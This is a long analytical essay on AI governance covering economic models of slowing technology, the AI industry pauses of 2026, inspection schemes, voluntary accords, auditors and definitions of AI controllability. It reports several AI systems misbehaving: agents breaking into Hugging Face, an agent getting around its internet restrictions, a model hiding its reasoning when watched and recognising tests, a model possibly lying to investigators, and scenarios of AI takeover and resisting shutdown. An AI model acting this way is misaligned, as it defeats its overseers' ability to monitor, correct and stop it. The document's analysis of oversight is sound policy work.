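Bostrom considers four possible remedies. People could restrict technological development, or they could change human motives so that hardly anyone wants to cause a catastrophe. Governments could establish policing good enough to stop almost any individual before he acts, or global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He has limited hope for the first two. Changing motives, for instance, would have to work on nearly everyone, because one person could cause a catastrophe with a type 1 technology. Policing would deal with type 1 and global governance with types 2a and 2b. To show what sufficient policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that officials monitor. He does not recommend building it now, and he acknowledges that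 a tyrant could use it.

Bostrom thus shares much of the pessimism of steps 1 to 3 about today's institutions, but he concludes that some technologies may require far stronger ones. AI could fit several rows of the table. A terrorist with a stolen model would be a type 1 danger, two states racing for military supremacy would be closest to type 2a, and a system whose developers had misjudged its aims would resemble type 0. Stronger policing would do little about a misjudged system unless officials understood it better than its developers did.

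### How fast a cautious society would adopt a technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), addresses whether people should slow a technology down, which is a separate question from whether they can. It models an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster and is useful in every sector, but it may turn out to be harmful. If this "disaster" happens, each sector that has adopted the technology suffers damage in proportion to how advanced it has become. Some sectors can then switch back, but in the rest the damage is permanent.

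Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If it is coming, it arrives at random at a rate λ per year. Each year without one is mildly good news, so the probability μ that people assign to it falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A planner who cares about total output should adopt the new technology in a sector when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the output gained this year by switching. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster strikes, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the bracket is the total loss from being stuck. That loss includes the old technology's lost output and all future damage δ in excess of the new technology's output, discounted at a rate ρ.

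At first, the planner's estimate of the probability of disaster is high and the new technology is hardly better than the old, so she waits. As the estimate falls and the technology's advantage grows, she adopts it in the sectors where it could do least harm, and later in the more dangerous ones. If she adopted it everywhere at once and a disaster followed, many sectors would be unable to switch back, and she would have learned of the danger too late to protect them.

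In the paper's worked example, people initially think there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, expect it after 20 years on average. The old technology grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and half the sectors cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With these values, the formula gives the following path if no disaster occurs.

| Year | Probability of a disaster | Share adopted if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Share adopted if it grows 3.8% a year |
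|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The faster-growing technology is slightly ahead in adoption at year 20, because it is already much better than the old one, but after that the planner adopts it more slowly, for two reasons. First, the damage grows along with the technology, so being stuck with it does more harm. A stream of damage that starts at one unit a year has a present value of about 71 units if it grows at 2.6%, but 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Second, when a technology grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of its value lies far ahead, so starting a year later loses little of it.

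In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. If officials don't know enough to set these taxes, they can still do better than nothing by temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors.

The result is a good argument for caution in hospitals and power grids, but it has little bearing on laboratories. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it, and it does harm only through use. A rule that delayed adoption would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during a test. The result also depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger merely by waiting.

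### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People also learn about a technology by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this together with learning by waiting. In each period a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, by developing or deploying it, and it cannot scale back down. Both scaling up and waiting reveal information, but scaling up risks making a dangerous technology permanent, and waiting postpones the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It may capture an outsized share of the gains, or not bear all the harm it does to others.

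The regulator could tax the firm, cap the technology at a fixed level or use a more elaborate policy, such as the "adaptive speed limit" that Koh and Sanguanmoo study. This limit caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets it at the pace she would choose if she ran the technology herself with only her own information.

Their first theorem is that no other policy guarantees society a better result than the speed limit does, across everything the firm might privately learn and all the permitted preferences it might have. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, so she cannot guarantee more than she could achieve by running the technology herself. The speed limit guarantees that much. If the firm stays below it, even a developer inclined to move too fast has found a reason to slow down, so society ends up no worse off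 than it would on the regulator's own path.

Their second theorem, which requires a finite number of technology levels, is that the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that is also "time-consistent". This means that, whatever has happened so far, no other rule would do at least as well in every case the regulator considers possible and better in some. She can therefore follow the policy without binding herself in advance, which is useful because governments rarely keep promises for decades.

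Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the same kind of limit remains best if slowing down also gives people time to make the technology safer. But their model assumes a single firm with no foreign rival, and a regulator who can see how far the firm has scaled up and reliably deter it from going further. The limit is a good rule for a regulator who can enforce it, but according to step 3, no such regulator exists for AI.

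### When delay adds to the danger

Some growth economists have argued that slowing down can itself be dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) models a world in which the risk of extinction rises with consumption unless people develop technologies to reduce it. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they move researchers from making goods to making things safe. The risk first rises and then falls. A later version by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develops the argument that if a dangerous technology already exists, standing still leaves people exposed to it, while faster growth may sooner bring the wealth and inventions that would end the danger.

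If the annual risk of a catastrophe is a constant h for D years, the chance of one in that period is 1 − e^(−hD). A hypothetical risk of 0.2% a year gives an 18% chance over a century and 9.5% over fifty years, so getting through the dangerous period twice as fast nearly halves the total risk. But if going twice as fast also doubles the annual risk, the total risk stays the same, and if it more than doubles the annual risk, the slower route is safer.

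The dispute over AI is therefore largely about whether existing dangers are greater than the danger of developing AI too quickly. Suppose that nuclear war, pandemics and other existing threats carry a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe, and that safe advanced AI would remove it. Delaying AI for a year then adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI itself by more than that. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% should oppose the delay, because even eliminating that risk would not be enough. If the risk is 10%, the delay needs to remove only a little more than a fiftieth of it. This comparison covers only catastrophes, so it leaves out the sick people who would die during the delay before a treatment exists.

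The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts such drawbacks and still finds the case for restraint strong in principle. It argues that a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably slow AI development considerably as AI approached transformative power. It is much less hopeful about what real governments can do, especially when they have to act together.

### The pauses of 2026

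AI companies briefly slowed down in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access, and the company said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved a model planned for October.

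These pauses refute the simplest version of step 3, in which competition makes any slowing impossible. They also began within days. But each company decided for itself what was dangerous and when to resume, and competition continued. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, lists new models from Anthropic and Google around the same time. Outsiders can't tell from a release date how long training had stopped or what the company had fixed.

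80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, explains that a lone company will not pause for long because each week it waits, rivals may take its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that pauses falls further behind when AI speeds up research. If AI makes research 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a rival makes nearly two months of progress at the old rate during a one-month pause.

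Some AI industry leaders have asked for help slowing development. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and who hopes for voluntary slowdowns until companies share a safety standard. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies coordinate the pace of development and let outside evaluators work inside them, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in evaluators. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI later gave evaluators some form of access and that Amodei has since published a five-part plan for legislation.

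Such statements fit two different situations. In the first, each company would rather have a general slowdown than win the race, and only doubts about whether the others would slow down hold it back. Reliable evidence that everyone had slowed would then be enough. In the second, each company likes a general slowdown but would like it even better if only its rivals slowed down, so evidence must be backed by penalties. Executives have reason to say they are in the first situation whichever one they are in.

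### Governments and the calls for a ban

Penalties would have to come from governments, and the US government has refused to impose them. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later, he signed an accord with six technology companies that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

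The public is more cautious. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polls in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and four in five want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. The Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a strict bill, up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to defy the president. Narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before training stronger ones, may pass more easily.

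On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Both could help if an accident crossed a border, but neither limits what either country may build. Some campaigners want a prohibition now. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, without waiting for another warning. The ban would come before the technology, which answers step 1, but it would need the same enforcement that McGinnis thought impossible.

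### Why the timing of a slowdown matters

In the Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for slowing down now. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He sees a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years, meaning that a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. He thinks the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he expects the risk to be lower in practice because they won't go that fast.

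Christiano acknowledges that he has no model behind these numbers. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By mid-November he thought the one-year risk was closer to 10% than to 1%, because of AI's rapid advances in mathematics and METR's findings at Anthropic. A forecast that changes this much in two months is a weak basis for any exact policy, though by the earlier calculation even his September figure would justify a delay that removed a modest part of the risk.

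Paul Christiano doubts the approach many people would prefer, which is to race now and slow down when an AI system looks dangerous. He doubts that slowing down would work by then, because AI companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him warning that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed it for safety reasons, someone might well steal the system or the methods behind it. The company would then have no lead over a less careful rival and would find it hard to keep waiting. He therefore wants companies to pause improvements in their algorithms until they can keep their models and research secret (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

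A late shutdown could also fail for political reasons. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that a system resisting control could recruit human allies and exploit their quarrels. Ordinary people might not know whether the government was stopping a dangerous machine or using one as an excuse to seize power.

Zvi agrees about theft but thinks people worry too much that rivals would catch up on their own if the leading companies paused. If he is right, the leaders have more time to spare than they claim, provided they protect what they have built from theft. Better security would also help a company that never paused, so competition obstructs this part of Christiano's proposal least.

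### What inspectors would have to detect

A company's managers can end a voluntary pause at short notice. A limit is binding if it applies to all competitors, someone other than the companies decides whether they have met its conditions, and breaking it brings a penalty. If the limit is also verified, each competitor has evidence that the others are obeying it. None of the pauses of 2026 was binding or verified in this sense.

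A limit on AI development has to be tied to something measurable. One option is to set safety checkpoints, where a company whose model has reached a dangerous level of ability must prove that it can control the model before making it stronger. This would delay safe projects only a little, but the tests have to be trustworthy. 80,000 Hours reports that when researchers tested OpenAI's Astra, it recognised the test about half the time, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. Checkpoints also apply only after a dangerous model exists, when someone could already steal it.

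The other option is a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, which is the closest real counterpart to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. Chips are much easier to count than abilities, but researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the effective computing power allowed under a fixed ceiling would grow 2.8-fold each year, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the ceiling to hold capability steady. OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by how well its models predict text before further training. This would capture gains from better algorithms but miss abilities that come from the further training. OpenAI also currently takes the measurements itself.

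Whichever measure governments chose, inspectors would first have to find any large stock of undeclared chips. This is the easiest task because few factories can make advanced chips and big data centres use a lot of power, although smuggling makes the count less reliable. Inspectors would then need to know what the declared computers were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could check that the recorded training would produce those snapshots. The scheme would expose a forbidden training run without constant surveillance, provided that nobody tampered with the chips or trained on chips that inspectors had not found.

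Better algorithms are much harder to detect. They can begin as an idea in one person's head, and AI agents doing research look much like agents working for customers, because both run on the same machines. This would make Christiano's pause on algorithmic progress especially difficult to verify. Inspectors would also have to watch for stolen models, since a government could obey every limit on training and still run a copy of somebody else's system. Inspections would have to be frequent, because if time horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in six months.

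McGinnis was therefore right that AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons in some respects, but his conclusion that verification is a "nonstarter" depended on AI research being small enough to do in a garage. As long as the leading models need giant data centres, inspectors can look for those facilities.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed a verified deal between the United States and China built around those data centres. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan. The deal would forbid the rapid progress that comes from automating AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040. Data centres that train leading models would publish their methods, which would make cheating harder to hide, and companies in several countries would be allowed to reach similar levels. Each side would also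 hold a switch that could destroy the other's new computing power if the deal collapsed, so that neither could use the slowdown to prepare a sudden push ahead. However, the switches would cover only computers added after the deal, so a government that broke it would still have the data centres it owned when it signed.

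## Whether institutions can be made faster

Slowing AI down or speeding institutions up would give institutions more time. Step 4 assumes that nobody can speed them up enough to matter.

### Voluntary rules

Soft law sets expectations through standards, codes and pledges that the state cannot enforce directly. It saves time because nobody has to wait for a legislature. Gary Marchant, who documented the pacing problem, argues for it in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Organisations can try out a soft rule, drop it if it fails and apply it across borders.

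Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. The more effective programmes had credible indirect enforcement, and people regarded them as legitimate. Leading journals, for example, publish stem cell research only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards, so ignoring the standards can damage a career.

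Companies faced no penalty for ignoring voluntary schemes for reporting nanomaterials. Britain's environment department asked companies in September 2006 to report the nanomaterials they made or used, and received 13 submissions in two years. The EPA opened a similar scheme in January 2008. After a year, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials, but the agency estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market were missing. Only four companies had agreed to the more demanding part, which involved producing new safety data. The scheme did save time, since it began nine years before the EPA issued its compulsory reporting rule.

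The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a larger test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they hack into other systems. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor is to check it again, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee all of this.

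The accord set no deadlines until 3 December. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed that day to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If they meet these deadlines, each will have an outside auditor within 93 days of signing, which is much faster than any statute in the previous sections.

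But the companies can decide for themselves what most of these promises mean. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditing firm could help design a company's controls and then judge them, or accept a contract that leaves out the worst risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord lacks these definitions.

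Government testers could provide a separate check. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine leading models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the federal testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the Food and Drug Administration's $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs. Even allowing for her campaign for stronger regulation, a centre with that budget could hardly examine every important model in depth.

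### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can also do the slow work of writing a rule before an emergency, and have the rule take effect as soon as a specified event happens. Officials then only have to establish that the event has happened.

The EU already has a modest rule of this kind. Its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, established on 1 June 2026, can issue a "qualified alert" when a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) explains that an alert activates the European Commission's powers to investigate, but it does not by itself restrict the model.

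A California state report published on 16 November proposes a much stronger power, which would let officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. A court fight lasting years, like the one industry groups waged against the EPA's ozone limit, would therefore come after the order took effect. California's legislature has not yet granted the power.

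Legislatures can also set default rules that apply automatically if an agency fails to write its own in time, as Kornbluh proposes for AI. In 1984 the US Congress told the EPA to set treatment standards for hundreds of hazardous wastes, and barred companies from burying a waste on land if the agency had not set a standard for it by May 1990. This gave industry as much reason as the agency to want the standards finished, and the EPA issued the last main set that month. However, an agency in a hurry may write a poor standard, and for AI the legislature would first have to agree on a default severe enough to worry companies.

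A trigger is harder to choose when it depends on the technology. A threshold for computing power is easy to state but goes out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, performance that took 10^25 operations when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would take fewer than 10^24 by December 2026. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute. One version of California's law on large developers, described by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer". Under the final law, a state department only recommends changes to the legislature.

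A trigger based on what a model can do is closer to the danger, but tests can be wrong. Suppose that one new model in fifty is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be false. Each false alarm could halt a useful product and make officials less willing to act on the next alarm. If officials made the trigger less sensitive to avoid false alarms, they would miss more of the 20 dangerous models. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever dangerous models are rare.

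A legislature that sets a trigger can also cancel or postpone it, as the EU did when it postponed the starting dates of its duties for high-risk AI systems. A rule written in advance therefore saves time only if its supporters are still strong enough to defend it when it becomes expensive.

### Licensed private auditors

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests dividing the regulator's work between the government and private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the targets.

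Private regulation would mainly save the time agencies spend writing detailed rules. A private regulator could change a test as soon as it stopped working, and could pay engineers more than a civil service can. Desai mentions a new American certification scheme that retests AI agents every quarter.

The government's check on the private regulators works well when accidents are frequent. Officials can count car crashes and compare one regulator's clients with another's. But they cannot wait for a catastrophe before judging a regulator, so they would have to look at near misses or the quality of its tests, which takes the same scarce expertise they hoped to hire from outside.

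California has adopted part of the idea. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to select "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028, nearly sixteen months after the law passed, to take the required steps (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on this law and on AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

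SB 813 creates verifiers but does not require developers to hire them. Under an early version, if a certified model injured somebody, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a reason to hire a verifier, but also a reason to look for the most lenient one. The final law omits the presumption. The November report, which Hadfield helped to advise on, recommends making outside audits compulsory.

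The obvious danger is capture, in which auditors come to serve the firms they audit. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. TNW reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models in its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided it free. Competition between auditors can make the problem worse. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones.

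According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the November report suggests that the state could license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies itself. There is good evidence for assignment from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited began to pollute less.

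Part of this success would probably carry over to AI, since auditors would no longer depend on their clients for the next contract. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is with chimney smoke, because a model may behave differently once it detects that it is being tested. Companies can also pressure the state instead of the auditor. In 2025, after opposition to California's law on large AI developers, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

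### AI that helps officials

McGinnis thought that AI differed from other fast technologies because it could help people govern all of them, including AI itself. He expected computers to find patterns in data that nobody had thought to look for, and to simulate the effects of policy changes. AI could act as a "fire alarm" for dangers whose causes were too complicated for officials to trace on their own. It would also help to dismiss imaginary dangers, so that fear did not prevent useful inventions. McGinnis therefore wanted governments to fund safe AI rather than restrict AI. He expected it to give people more facts in common, though not to end political disagreement.

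*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world could make a century of technological progress in a decade. The amount of research people do grows by only a few per cent a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. At ten times the historical speed, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

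MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help with many of the resulting problems, so people can leave those until better AI exists. They want people to start early on problems where that help would come too late. These include preventing a small group from gaining power that nobody could take back, and agreeing on how to treat digital minds and divide up resources in space before anyone has much to lose from a fair rule. They also want officials to understand AI better and developers to speed up work on tools for forecasting and group decisions.

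Measured results from governments are much less dramatic. About 20,000 British officials tried Microsoft's AI assistant in late 2024 and said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. One department that studied its own staff found no good evidence that they had become more productive. A British tool called Consult did better at a narrower task, sorting more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. This shortens an early step in making policy, but ministers still have to decide what to do, and summarising responses faster does not reduce disagreement from companies and voters.

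Governments also tend to get new tools late. If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, an agency whose models are a year older than those inside an AI company can use them only for tasks an eighth as long. Regulators could demand access to the newest models, but would then depend on the companies they regulate.

Officials also need systems they can trust, which may be difficult when the subject is AI. In a six-day inquiry after the Hugging Face break-in, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. But a version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had "lied" to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

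Checking a random sample by hand would catch a careless model more easily than a deceptive one. If a model misreported 10 of 70,000 messages and an investigator read 1,000 chosen at random, she would miss all ten about 87% of the time. Ten accidental errors would rarely matter, but a deceptive model would misreport the messages that mattered. Using models from different companies would help if they did not make the same mistakes or cooperate. These problems are not a reason to stop using AI to sort letters, but they limit how much officials can shorten an investigation of AI by handing it to AI. Taking advice from these systems is much safer than giving them authority.

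### Defences that need no official decision

Some defences work without anyone in government making a decision at the time. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose many independent devices that would watch for attacks and for one another's malfunctions. They worry that a central surveillance agency would abuse its power. The devices would reveal nothing to anyone unless somebody crossed a tripwire agreed in advance. The US National Security Agency once tried a related design, Thinthread, which kept people's information encrypted unless a judge found good reason to suspect them. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

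Peterson and colleagues would combine this monitoring with Drexler's "active shield", so that the system could also stop an attack. They see a chance to design the shield in time, because engineers can simulate advanced nanomachines long before anyone can build them. AI gives defenders less time, because a complete design for a piece of software is already the software, while a nanomachine is harmless until someone builds it.

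The scheme needs secure computers, since an attacker could otherwise take over the shield. Peterson and colleagues report that computer scientists have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. Companies rarely use these techniques because the industry has built trillions of dollars' worth of business on insecure systems and would have to replace nearly everything. Peterson and colleagues expect companies to respond to a serious attack by spending even more on familiar methods that do not work, since untested ones look reckless in an emergency.

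They suggest growing secure systems inside the existing ones until the old systems become unnecessary, much as personal computers displaced mainframes. They also compare this to earthquake codes, which require owners to strengthen old buildings when they renovate them. That approach works, but slowly, and some institution has to write and enforce the code. Somebody would also have to choose the monitoring system's tripwires and decide what the shield could do to people who crossed them. The system would react quickly, but people would first have to settle the same political questions as for any other trigger.

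Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a looser version called "defensive acceleration" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases and secure software. Anyone can start working on these without a treaty or a majority in parliament, and most would be useful even if the feared attack never came. Somebody still has to pay for them, and cleaner air would not stop an AI system that has already taken control of a company's computers.

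Buterin acknowledges that defence may not be enough. As a fallback for emergencies, *d/acc: one year later* (2025) suggests that large AI chips should stop working unless three international bodies renew their permission every week. The bodies could then cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. Governments would first have to get such chips installed, and the bodies would still have to agree on when to make the cut.

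### Which delays remain

Each stage of delay described earlier has at least a partial remedy, except for the political agreement that binding rules require.

| Stage of delay | What would shorten it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | Continuous audits; California's proposal to cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours | The deadline does not help if the company has not noticed either |
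| Gathering evidence | AI analysis; auditors with access to the models | The AI or the auditor may be untrustworthy |
| Passing a law | Soft law avoids this stage; triggers move it earlier | Companies can ignore soft law, and legislators can cancel a trigger |
| Writing the details | Private regulators; default rules after a missed deadline | Lenient auditors; hasty standards |
| Court challenges | Orders that apply while a court reviews them | A court may suspend the order |
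| Enforcement | Licensed auditors working inside companies | Capture |

Decentralised defence is not in the table because it does not shorten any of these stages. It reduces the harm that happens while an institution is still deciding, which may be just as useful.

Soft law doesn't need political agreement, but it can't compel anyone, and a trigger needs that agreement in advance. Compulsory audits and emergency shutdown orders would both be fast once they existed, but California has to pass statutes to create them. Its legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about nine-fold between those two dates. A bill passed by a two-thirds majority in both houses could take effect at once.

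## What makes an AI system controllable, and whether one can be built

Step 5 of the argument takes for granted that developers can build a controllable AI system, which some computer scientists deny.

### What the definition requires

An AI system is controllable if authorised overseers can direct it, correct it and shut it down without it resisting. They can direct it if it does the tasks they set and keeps within the limits they impose. They can correct it if they can change its aims or behaviour, for instance by retraining it. Shutting it down includes shutting down any copies it has made. Resistance includes deception as well as open defiance. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a similar requirement, that an agent follow its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Without this requirement, a system could meet all the other conditions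 by ensuring that its overseers never wanted to stop it.

The proper way to shut down depends on the situation. A surgical robot, for example, should probably close the wound before shutting down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore ties the shutdown requirement to specified circumstances. It also drops an older condition that a system must never bring about its own shutdown, since people might want a system to ask for shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

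Four other properties are easy to mistake for controllability. For each of the five, the table describes an imaginary system that has it but none of the other four.

| Property | Meaning | A system with only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Authorised overseers can direct, correct and stop it, and it does not resist | A sales agent on the open internet that has learned to frighten customers, by methods nobody foresaw. It ignores strangers' orders, but its owners can retrain or stop it |
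| Aligned | Its aims are good or match what people want | A benevolent medical system that spreads through hospital computers, surprises its makers and refuses all orders, including orders to stop |
| Predictable | People can tell in advance what it will do | A computer worm that wipes files every Friday and that nobody can recall |
| Confined | Barriers limit what it can reach | A hostile, erratic system that ignores its operators but runs on a sealed computer |
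| Obedient | It carries out any order, whoever gives it | An agent on the open internet that does whatever the last person said, often in unexpected ways, even if a thief tells it to lock out its owners |

Predictability matters less for control than it may seem, because people can stop some systems whose behavior they can't predict. For example, anyone can close a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, people might still be able to stop such a system.

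In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives on to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for him. The guess about the toilet would not help if the passenger had asked to stop because he saw smoke coming from the engine. A controllable car could still make such guesses, provided the passenger could overrule them, but under delegated control he has no say.

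### Losing control of a machine and losing control of events

People who fear losing control may mean that a machine will stop obeying them, or that they will no longer be able to get what they need. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writers on AI discuss the first possibility and that many never define control. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and a farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook does not control his dinner.

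Control in this sense needs four things. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The people and machines doing the work must not pursue conflicting goals. AI can damage any of these without taking over. For example, courts can receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can examine, and an airline's chatbot granted discounts that company policy did not allow.

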